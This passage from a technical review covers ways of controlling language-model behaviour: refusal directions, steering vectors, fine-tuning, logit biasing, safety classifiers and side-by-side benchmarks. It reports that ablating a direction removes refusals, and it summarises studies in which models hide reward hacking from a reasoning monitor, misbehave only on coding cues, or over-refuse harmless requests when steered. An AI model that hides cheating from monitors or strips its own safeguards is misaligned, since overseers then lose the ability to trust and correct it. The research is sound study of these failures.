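The best-known evidence for a single concept direction comes from refusal. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and projecting out one direction sharply reduced the refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined a question about the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

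However, their vector came from comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it could represent harm as well as refusal. Khindkar and Povarova cite later work that found the two represented separately, at different token positions. Other directions could also control refusal.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for other directions that raise refusal when added and lower it when removed, with little effect on harmless requests. They found cones of such directions rather than isolated ones. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions that uses no negative amount of any of them. If the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them, and (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both lie inside it. The models they tested had refusal cones with up to five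 basic directions, although control became less reliable as that number grew, particularly in small models.

The same experiments showed a limit to the two-number example. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction at a right angle to the difference of means. Removing either direction left the other unchanged at the layer of the edit but weakened it in later layers, because the layers in between are not linear and can mix directions that started out separate. A right angle therefore doesn't guarantee that an edit is specific. When the researchers required independence at every layer, they still found several directions that affected refusal, each weaker than the last. They trained all of these directions on the same target answers, so they may have missed mechanisms that differ more.

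Joad and colleagues asked whether different kinds of refusal share a direction. They computed a direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions, and requests that treat the model as a person. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at a right angle. A few pairs were close to 0.

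Despite these differences, all 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. In Gemma-2-9B, steering along any of them made the model refuse 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The two rates rose together as steering strength increased. None of the directions appears to encode which requests deserve refusal, and a developer would need that information to add refusals without adding over-refusals.

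The directions did change how the model refused. One taken from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and one from requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human. Khindkar and Povarova measured a similar shift in wording. They asked Gemma-2-9B about its hidden instructions, which it already refused to reveal, and added the direction for harmful content. Words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with about 1 to 2 when they added random vectors of the same size. The model still refused most of the time, but as though the question were dangerous. The test used only ten prompts, though all ten showed the effect. In a related test, they amplified sparse features linked to harmful content, and the model declined to explain how to learn Spanish, calling it "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

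Models also refuse because they don't know the answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts to compare these refusals with safety refusals. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unsupported, and another makes a similar request about a real but sensitive target. The other two are near-copies that the model can properly answer. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

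The cosine similarity Son and colleagues found is higher than most of the values Joad and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Son and colleagues matched their prompts on topic and wording, so fewer irrelevant differences entered the vectors. They also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a shared component, but this follows arithmetically from the cosine similarity, so it isn't additional evidence.

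Classifiers trained on safety refusals recognized knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. Classifiers trained on knowledge refusals recognized safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The signal specific to knowledge refusals stayed near zero through most of the network and became clear only in the last layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. They kept only prompt sets that all six models handled as intended, so the prompts are all clear cases and the account may not fit borderline requests.

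*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) measures how many directions a developer needs to control a behavior. A behavior has steering dimension t if control improves with each added direction up to t and then levels off. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, safety refusals had dimension one, as Arditi and colleagues would predict. Several different directions worked about equally well, as expected from the cones.

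By contrast, when the model refused harmless questions because an instruction told it to refuse everything, even five directions together couldn't reliably control its refusals. Projecting out the directions barely affected Llama's refusals and damaged Qwen's text. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal outside safety has a richer geometry.

Two features of the experiment make that conclusion less certain. First, the instruction stays in the prompt, where the model can attend to it while generating every token, so the test may partly measure how hard it is to override an instruction. Second, Wang and colleagues took these directions from the last token of finished answers, after the model had already refused, whereas the safety directions came from prompts alone. The directions from finished answers may therefore record that the model refused without being the ones that lead it to refuse.

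### How one direction can be enough

A single direction can control a behavior even when the model represents the underlying concept with several. Suppose a model refuses whenever the two numbers in h add up to more than 3. Dangerous requests raise the first number, and requests for private information raise the second. A dangerous request for private information might give (2, 2), which totals 4, so the model refuses. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, 2), which totals 2, so the model no longer refuses. Projecting out (0, 1) also prevents the refusal. For a harmless request at (0.5, 0.5), adding 2.5 along either direction raises the total to 3.5 and causes a refusal.

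Each direction therefore passes both of the tests that Arditi and colleagues used, although the model's decision depends on both numbers. That dependence shows up only on other requests. For example, the model still refuses a request that gives (0, 4) after the developer projects out (1, 0). Similarly, when Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

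Real models seem to have something like the shared total. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break their 11 directions into features and found a small core of features that recurred across the categories, plus many specific to one style or subject. Pushing along any of these directions activates the core, which would explain why the refusal rates barely differed, while the other features change the wording. They tested models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may separate the kinds of refusal more.

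A developer therefore can't infer from successful steering which vector the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is true in general for edits at a single layer, because large families of vectors produce indistinguishable behavior. For example, if some direction n has no effect on later layers, then the steering vectors d and d + n have the same effect on the output.

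### Are directions concepts?

Most of these methods are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents high-level concepts as directions in its activations. Chris Olah of Anthropic described two parts of it in 2024. The first is that scaling represents intensity, so a larger activation along a direction means more of the concept or more confidence that it is present. The second is that concepts combine by addition, so the network represents a text that is both informal and critical with the sum of the two concepts' vectors. Adding vectors often steers a model in the intended way, and simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activations, which both support the hypothesis.

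The two Hewitt experiments described earlier each contradict one of these parts. In one, a single vector steers toward four different tasks at four strengths, so scaling a direction can change which behavior it produces. In the other, the sum of two vectors steers toward an unrelated third task, so adding directions does not always combine their effects. Both results make sense given how a neuron works. Raising α moves the activations along a straight line, and the gates of different neurons in later layers can open and close along the way.

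Hewitt trained these vectors to do this, so an obvious objection is that they are artificial. He answers that no one has shown a difference of means or a sparse feature to be more natural. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and vectors learned by gradient descent steer better while preserving text quality. He argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples. He accepts that such a definition may exist.

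Better steering doesn't answer the objection, since a more effective vector could be less like anything the model normally uses. Hewitt's demand for a definition is stronger, because without one nobody can tell in advance which vectors are safe to scale or combine. He grants that some directions may be linear, but he objects to relying on linearity in safety work and recommends testing each intervention thoroughly instead.

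### Does the model compute from the edit?

One way to make "natural" precise is to compare an edit with the changes that occur in the model without intervention. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) made this comparison in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, starting with an edit that the model does use. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track a hidden yes-or-no value through a series of moves, writing the current value after each one. Then they changed the internal representation of that value at one token and left the written token alone. The model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. With equally complex edits in unrelated directions, it did so about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had given the model a value to compute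 from and had not just changed its answer.

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, which come from averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. One vector made a Qwen model turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and another made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. Both models started from prompts with scrambled examples. As a reference, they copied in the activations from a correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. The vectors produced 54% and 82% of the reference effect, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference between activations on the scrambled and correct prompts. When shrunk to the length of that difference, they produced less than 2%. Copying the correct activation at only the chosen layer did no better.

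These vectors came from averages, which many researchers would consider more natural than Hewitt's learned vectors, but they worked only at sizes far outside the model's usual range, which supports his reply. Their direction still mattered to some extent. Among five vectors of the same length, only the function vector had a strong effect in Llama. In Qwen, three of the other four worked slightly better than the function vector, including one built for a different task.

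Shih and colleagues also tested whether the effect lasts once the vector is removed. They added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the vector had put the model into a new state that the model then maintained, subtracting it a few layers later should have made little difference. Instead, subtracting it early eliminated the effect on the task. Much of the effect survived only when they subtracted it late in the network, where unrelated vectors of the same size had also begun to change the answer. They found no evidence that the model had quickly turned the vector into a state of its own. For honesty, the equivalent would be a vector that makes replies honest only while it is present, without changing the information or plan from which the model builds them.

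Refusal may be a more favorable case than these word tasks, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked strongly on them. Arditi and colleagues added their refusal vector at its original length, so the push equaled the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. Its size was therefore natural at the position where they measured it, although they applied it to every token. Finding out whether the model then maintains such a push by itself would require the same test of adding and subtracting, which Shih and colleagues ran only on word tasks.

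## How is behavior controlled through outputs?

To control a model's behavior through its outputs, a developer only has to specify what text she wants, whereas to steer or clamp the model she has to choose a vector and a place to apply it. She can train the model to produce the text she wants, change the probabilities of particular tokens during generation, or have a second model check the result.

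### Training on answers

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects questions with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable. If x is a question and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of the example answer, training minimizes

−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each term is small when the model assigns a high probability to the example's next token. For the misleading model, a good example would be an answer that mentions the heater's recall.

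In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and a fixed rule or a second model gives each one a reward R. A common version maximizes the average of

R(x, y) − β log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))

Here p₀ is the model before RL, and β sets how strongly the second term keeps the new model close to the old one. That term compares only the probabilities the two models assign to text, so it doesn't directly limit internal change. Neither formula includes activations, so two models that give every answer the same probability score the same, even if they compute those probabilities differently.

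Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimizes

−log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]), where r(y) = log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))

The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability than the rejected one, relative to the starting model.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI training method that combines SFT and RL. In SFT, the model learns from examples that reason about written safety policies. RL then penalizes unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including safe partial answers. Earlier refusal training taught models to comply or refuse based on their judgment of the user's intent. In controlled experiments and a comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3, the new method made answers more helpful and the remaining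 failures less severe. It also improved safety on requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

### What training changes inside

Many internal changes can make a behavior rarer, and *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Training might remove the mechanism behind the behavior, build a competing one, or rotate the representation that supports it. It might also keep the model out of the states in which the mechanism is active, or weaken the link from those states to the text the model produces.

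Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to be more or less repetitive, and more or less sycophantic, using either SFT or DPO. For each behavior, they found a small set of directions, within selected neurons, along which the model's activations varied when the behavior occurred. They then measured the overlap between these directions before and after training, where 1 means the directions did not move and 0 means the new ones are at right angles to the old. The average overlap was 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. They conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a behavior's internal geometry, while reward-based training mostly changes how the model uses the geometry it already has.

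However, DPO may have moved the directions less partly because it changed the behavior less. On one of the paper's measures of sycophancy, the two models trained with DPO toward opposite behaviors scored 0.370 and 0.342, while the two trained with SFT scored 0.886 and 0.442. The controlled comparison also did not include RL on the model's own answers. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared SFT with RL and found that after either one, a model still shared most of its features with the base model.

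When training makes a model less toxic, it can be hard to locate the change responsible. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO made GPT-2 less toxic while barely changing any of its weights. The neuron output vectors that promote toxic words were still there. An early explanation was that DPO kept those few neurons from firing strongly. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested this in four models by copying the neurons' activations after DPO into the original model. The 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the improvement. The rest came from small shifts across the network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved toward it, leaving a net reduction.

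### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

Training can also change the start of an answer much more than the rest. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly altered the probabilities of the first few tokens. An answer that began as a refusal usually continued as one, but if it began differently, the training did little to correct it.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to models generating each token to fit the text before it. Once the model has written "I can't help", the rest of the refusal is already likely, so there is little pressure during training to change anything later in the answer.

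Researchers have since developed training methods that affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) organized DPO into stages and measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0 with the staged version. Over the whole answer, the staged version's suppression was about three times as strong in all three models tested.

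*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model write an assessment and a decision before it replies. The effect of training then spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the safety of the reply changed to match. The design therefore still concentrates safety early in the text, but in an explicit judgment rather than the first words of a refusal.

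A model may still detect harm even when its safety training has only a shallow effect on outputs. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a safety signal persists inside the model throughout long answers. The signal is clearest at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and inserting that marker again partway through an answer can trigger a refusal. In such cases the model already had the relevant information, but its training hadn't taught it to act on that information that late in an answer.

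### Changing token probabilities

A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the model's choice of words as it writes. Before choosing a token, the model gives every candidate v a raw score z(v), called a logit. She adds a constant δ to the logits of the tokens she favors:

z′(v) = z(v) + δ if v is a favored token, and z′(v) = z(v) otherwise

The softmax function then turns the new logits into probabilities:

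P(v) = exp(z′(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z′(u))

Suppose the text so far is "This heater was" and only three words can follow. The developer favors "recalled" and sets δ to 1.5.

| Next word | Logit | Probability | New logit | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| inspected | 2.0 | 67% | 2.0 | 36% |
| recalled | 1.0 | 24% | 2.5 | 59% |
| sold | 0.0 | 9% | 0.0 | 5% |

The odds of "recalled" rise by a factor of exp(1.5), or about 4.5, while the ratio between the other two words stays the same. The edit would have the same effect for a heater that no one had recalled, because it makes the word more likely whether or not it is true.

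*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park et al., 2026) applies this method to reading level, politeness and toxicity, which depend more on word choice than honesty does. Its version, SWAI, measures how much more often each token appears in one kind of text, such as elementary-level writing, than in others, and gives rare tokens less weight. At each step, SWAI adds δ to the logits of the tokens most typical of the target style, choosing only from the model's most likely next tokens so that it doesn't force in words that don't fit.

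With Llama 3.1 8B, SWAI produced the intended one of three reading levels 84.5% of the time, compared with 37.1% for a written instruction. For politeness, the accuracies were 77.2% and 56.7%. A chatbot developer would probably see smaller gains, because the experiments used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Control of reading level was best at δ = 1.5 and got worse at higher values. To test control in both directions, the experiments also included toxic text as a target, and SWAI succeeded only 38% of the time.

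Logit changes can affect refusals too. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared a safety-trained Qwen model with its base version on harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most. The top ten included "I", "cannot", "but" and a comma. Adding 5 to the logits of all 50 tokens in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 cut its rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%. Doing the same with random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%.

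When the researchers prevented the model from using any of the 50 tokens, the rate of harmful answers rose only to 41.5%, so the model could often avoid harm without them. This weakens the researchers' inference that safety relies on a small set of tokens. Increasing a token's logit by 5 also multiplies its odds by about 148 at every step. The test used only harmful requests, so a model that had started refusing everything would have scored just as well.

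### Classifiers around the model

A classifier screens a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one such system, built at Anthropic. The researchers began with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to write example requests and answers, which the researchers then varied through translation, paraphrase and simulated attacks.

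One trained classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's output. After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore still see the text as the model writes it. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

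That system judged inputs and outputs separately, and testers found attacks in which neither looked harmful alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so the paper put a less compute-intensive check in front of it. In the production version, this check is a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads activations the guarded model has already computed. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system decides by averaging the two scores.

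| Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

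The saving in cost is the clearest result. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the production version adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The evidence on robustness is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the older design's rate. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the comparison. The production version's refusal rate of 0.050% is far below the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design's rate was only 0.073% when the researchers rebuilt and recalibrated it.

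This system mixes levels of abstraction, since it uses a probe to read a concept from activations but acts by blocking text. The probe and classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either alone.

Cost also affects how other companies screen text. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes how OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content a slower reasoning model should assess. To avoid delays, that assessment sometimes runs separately from the conversation, so it may finish too late to block an answer. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also began monitoring all tool use by outside customers for misaligned behavior, which added significant computing costs.

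A low average refusal rate can hide many refusals of harmless requests in particular subjects. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that blocked nearly all biology questions and deliberately caught many probably harmless cybersecurity requests. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

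When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead, which can distort measurements of the main model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in outside tests affected by the safeguards.

### The case for working on outputs

A model harms users through what it says and does, and controlling its outputs changes that directly. The developer with the misleading model can count how many answers omit the recall before and after an intervention. She doesn't need to know whether the model represents honesty as one direction or several, or whether a feature's label is accurate.

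She can also correct mistakes without such a theory. In summer 2026, Anthropic's staff spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to the weaker model. The new rules were in ordinary language, so outside experts could comment on them, which would be much harder with a list of neurons.

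### Good outputs without good reasons

The main objection is that many internal processes can produce the same acceptable answer. Suppose training teaches the misleading model to mention recalls. It may have become generally honest, or honest only about faults while still misleading customers about prices. If all the training examples and tests concern faults, both versions get the same scores.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced a model with this kind of split. Earlier research had shown that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. One proposed remedy was to add good examples to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless chat answers.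 They asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each.

Mixing in good examples taught the model to behave well in ordinary chat, but the bad behavior remained in contexts that looked like programming. In ordinary chat, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in every mixture, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the insecure examples. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned.

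Training on good answers afterwards worked much better. After GPT-4o had been trained only on insecure code, training it on 10,000 good chat answers lowered the rate with the coding instruction to 0.41%, compared with 0% for the original model. Without the instruction, the rate was close to zero.

An output test did find the problem, but the researchers knew which cue to try because they had chosen the bad examples themselves. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with her training data would have to guess which cue to try.

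She may not be able to find out by reading the model's written reasoning, because that reasoning is also text that training can change, even when the reward applies only to final answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a creative-writing experiment in which the share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%. That habit is harmless, but it shows that rewarding answers can also change the reasoning.

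Direct pressure on the reasoning can do more damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) studied a small Qwen model whose training had rewarded it for passing visible programming tests while its reasoning looked clean to a monitor. Hidden tests showed that it cheated on 86.3% of problems. The monitor flagged only 1.4% of the cheating solutions, a lower rate than the 2.9% it flagged among solutions that weren't cheating. The researchers chose this version of the model because it hid its failures, so the figures illustrate how badly monitoring can fail and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

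They then trained the model further, rewarding reasoning that made its final output easier to predict, without any feedback from the monitor. Cheating fell to 26.6%, but the monitor caught only 37.4% of what remained, with false alarms at 3.9%. This training on text therefore repaired part of the damage caused by the earlier training on text.

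## Which level gives the strongest control in side-by-side tests?

Most of the results so far come from different models, targets and scoring rules, so nobody can rank the levels by comparing the numbers. A fair comparison uses the same model, targets and judge for every method. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 do this, each comparing prompting with at least one of the three levels. In all four, prompting gave the best balance of control and quality, although it did not always give the strongest control.

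### Inserting a concept into an answer

The first large comparison was AxBench, which Wu and colleagues ran on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two small chat models from Google. They tried to make the models work each of 500 concepts into answers to ordinary instructions, for example by bringing the Golden Gate Bridge into an answer about something else. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it addressed the instruction and whether it was fluent.

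The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that leaves the concept out scores 0, however good it is otherwise. For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions, chose the best strength for each concept and scored it on the other half.

The table also gives detection scores, which measure how well each method recognizes text that contains the concept. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

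| Method | Steering, Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Steering, Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Steering, average of four settings | Detection, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (learned edits to activations at several layers) | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning, 20 concepts only | 0.714 | – | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights) | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 | – |
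| ReFT-r1 (learned direction) | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse feature, chosen by label | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse feature, chosen with labeled examples | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting came first and fine-tuning second. Sparse features did worse than even a simple difference of means. This is surprising because the 500 concepts were labels of sparse features in these models, which should have given the features an advantage. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are part of the problem because they tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas.

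How well a method detected a concept was a poor guide to how well it steered the model. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. Using labeled examples to choose the sparse feature that best detected each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

Fine-tuning's lead over the concept level depends partly on how LoReFT is classified. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning because it trains on example answers, but it learns an edit to activations, and a later benchmark counts it as steering. Without LoReFT, the two levels are close on the larger model at layer 20, where LoRA scored 0.602 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.630, but LoRA leads at layer 31, by 0.580 to 0.401. Wu and colleagues did not run full fine-tuning on that model.

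Prompting also gained the most from model size. Its score at layer 20 rose by 0.34 from the smaller model to the larger one, compared with 0.12 for ReFT-r1 and 0.04 for sparse features. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is plausible because larger models generally follow instructions better.

### Choosing better features

AxBench may have underrated sparse features by choosing the wrong ones. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which track what is in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. One input feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model fires on the word "primary". At high strength it makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from that word. An output feature in layer 22 promotes words for hair, and at moderate strength the model writes a coherent sentence about a girl whose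 hair is a mess.

To find output features, Arad and colleagues list the 20 tokens that a feature's output vector promotes most. They then amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check how likely the highest-ranked of those tokens becomes. The test takes one run of the model per feature and needs no labeled examples.

Keeping only features that did well on this test raised the AxBench score in Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The layer 31 score is higher than ReFT-r1's but still about half of what prompting achieved.

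The selection explains only part of the improvement over AxBench. Before any filtering, Arad and colleagues already scored 0.293 and 0.387 where Wu and colleagues had measured 0.191 and 0.140, so something else in their procedure also helped. The filter may also make the test easier, because each AxBench concept comes from one feature, and discarding a weak feature probably discards its concept too. In a separate test on randomly chosen features, a threshold ten times lower removed about 60% of them. A developer who needs a feature for honesty can't drop that concept if its feature steers badly.

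Other groups have since confirmed that selection matters. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a different selection method that raised the average steering score in Qwen-2.5-3B from 0.171 to 0.399. The relative gain was smallest in Gemma-2-9B, the largest model tested. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behavior are often not the best ones for steering it. It recommends also using similar features for the same concept.

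*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that describes both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. The two descriptions had different meanings for 70.7% of the features for which the agent could describe both reliably. For instance, a feature might activate on words about cats and promote words such as "cute" and "lovely". Using these descriptions to choose features worked better on AxBench than using Arad and colleagues' filter. Some of the weakness of sparse features in AxBench therefore came from choosing them by labels that describe only what activates them.

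### Control against side effects

AxBench checks only whether a steered answer stays relevant and fluent. A method could pass both checks and still make the model worse at math or more likely to help with dangerous requests. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader test called SteerScope, which covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and uses 15 metrics. The models are again Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, tested on up to 500 concepts from the AxBench set. The metrics that need more compute use 50 concepts, and full fine-tuning uses 20.

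One metric, concept expression, measures control on the same scale from 0 to 2. Eleven others measure side effects:

- relevance and fluency
- language understanding, general knowledge, easy math problems and strict instruction-following
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias
- how often the model answers harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones

The remaining three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data.

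To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues compare the steered model with the unsteered one on each metric and divide the loss by the metric's range. The composite is the average:

composite = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

Each d is positive if steering made the model worse and negative if it made the model better. A composite of 0.10 means the model lost an average of ten percentage points per metric.

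Some activation steering methods achieved stronger control than prompting, but all of them also had a higher, and therefore worse, composite. The best example is A-PSR, which applies Heyman and Vandeputte's imitation of a written instruction at every layer. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12.

The next table shows results on Gemma-2-9B for English instructions and concepts that concern ordinary text. Each figure is the change from the unsteered model's score on a scale from 0 to 2. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the composed instructions, tailoring one to each concept. The fixed instruction told Gemma to include the concept even if the answer made no sense.

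| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composed instruction | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed instruction | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning (15 concepts) | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RePS (learned direction) | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
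| Sparse feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

In these tests, the level matters less than whether a method was trained on its effect on the output. RePS and the difference of means each add a single direction, but RePS, which is trained to change answers, gained three times as much. Yang and colleagues likewise found that learned interventions generally balanced control and side effects better than directions taken from averages or a sparse autoencoder, though they did not select sparse features by their effect on the output.

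The wording of the instruction also made a large difference. The fixed instruction produced the strongest concept expression in this test but made answers much less relevant. Each prompting result in these comparisons therefore reflects a particular prompt, and a developer who writes a careless one may do worse than A-PSR.

A-PSR needs more data than a prompt, though. With 144 examples per concept, it beat the composed instruction on the combined AxBench-style score, with a gain of 1.18 compared with 1.03. In another test with 24 examples, it fell behind, at 0.91 compared with 1.06. A difference of means keeps more of its effect when examples are scarce, but its effect is smaller to begin with.

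### What the composite can hide

A composite of 0.12 could mean that a model lost 12 points on all eleven metrics, or that it lost 66 points on two and nothing on the other nine. Equal weighting gives both outcomes the same score, although the second might make the model unusable.

Gains can also cancel losses in the composite. Suppose steering makes a model refuse less, so that it answers 40% of harmful requests instead of 10% and refuses 5% of harmless ones instead of 35%. The first change adds 0.30 to the sum and the second subtracts 0.30, so the composite stays at zero even though the model answers more harmful requests. Yang and colleagues found that false refusals often moved differently from the other metrics on the larger model, so this kind of cancellation is a realistic concern.

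To check how much the equal weights mattered, the researchers drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often another method beat the composed instruction on both control and side effects. When all sets of weights were equally likely, this happened in fewer than 0.2% of draws on either model. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, it happened in 11% of draws on the smaller model and 8% on the larger one.

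The result is therefore robust for someone who cares about all the metrics roughly equally. A safety team often cares mainly about one or two, such as harmful answers, and would need to look at those directly. The test also doesn't measure how much control a developer needs. If a composed instruction leaves too many misleading answers, she might reasonably accept the extra side effects of A-PSR.

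### From intent to exact wording

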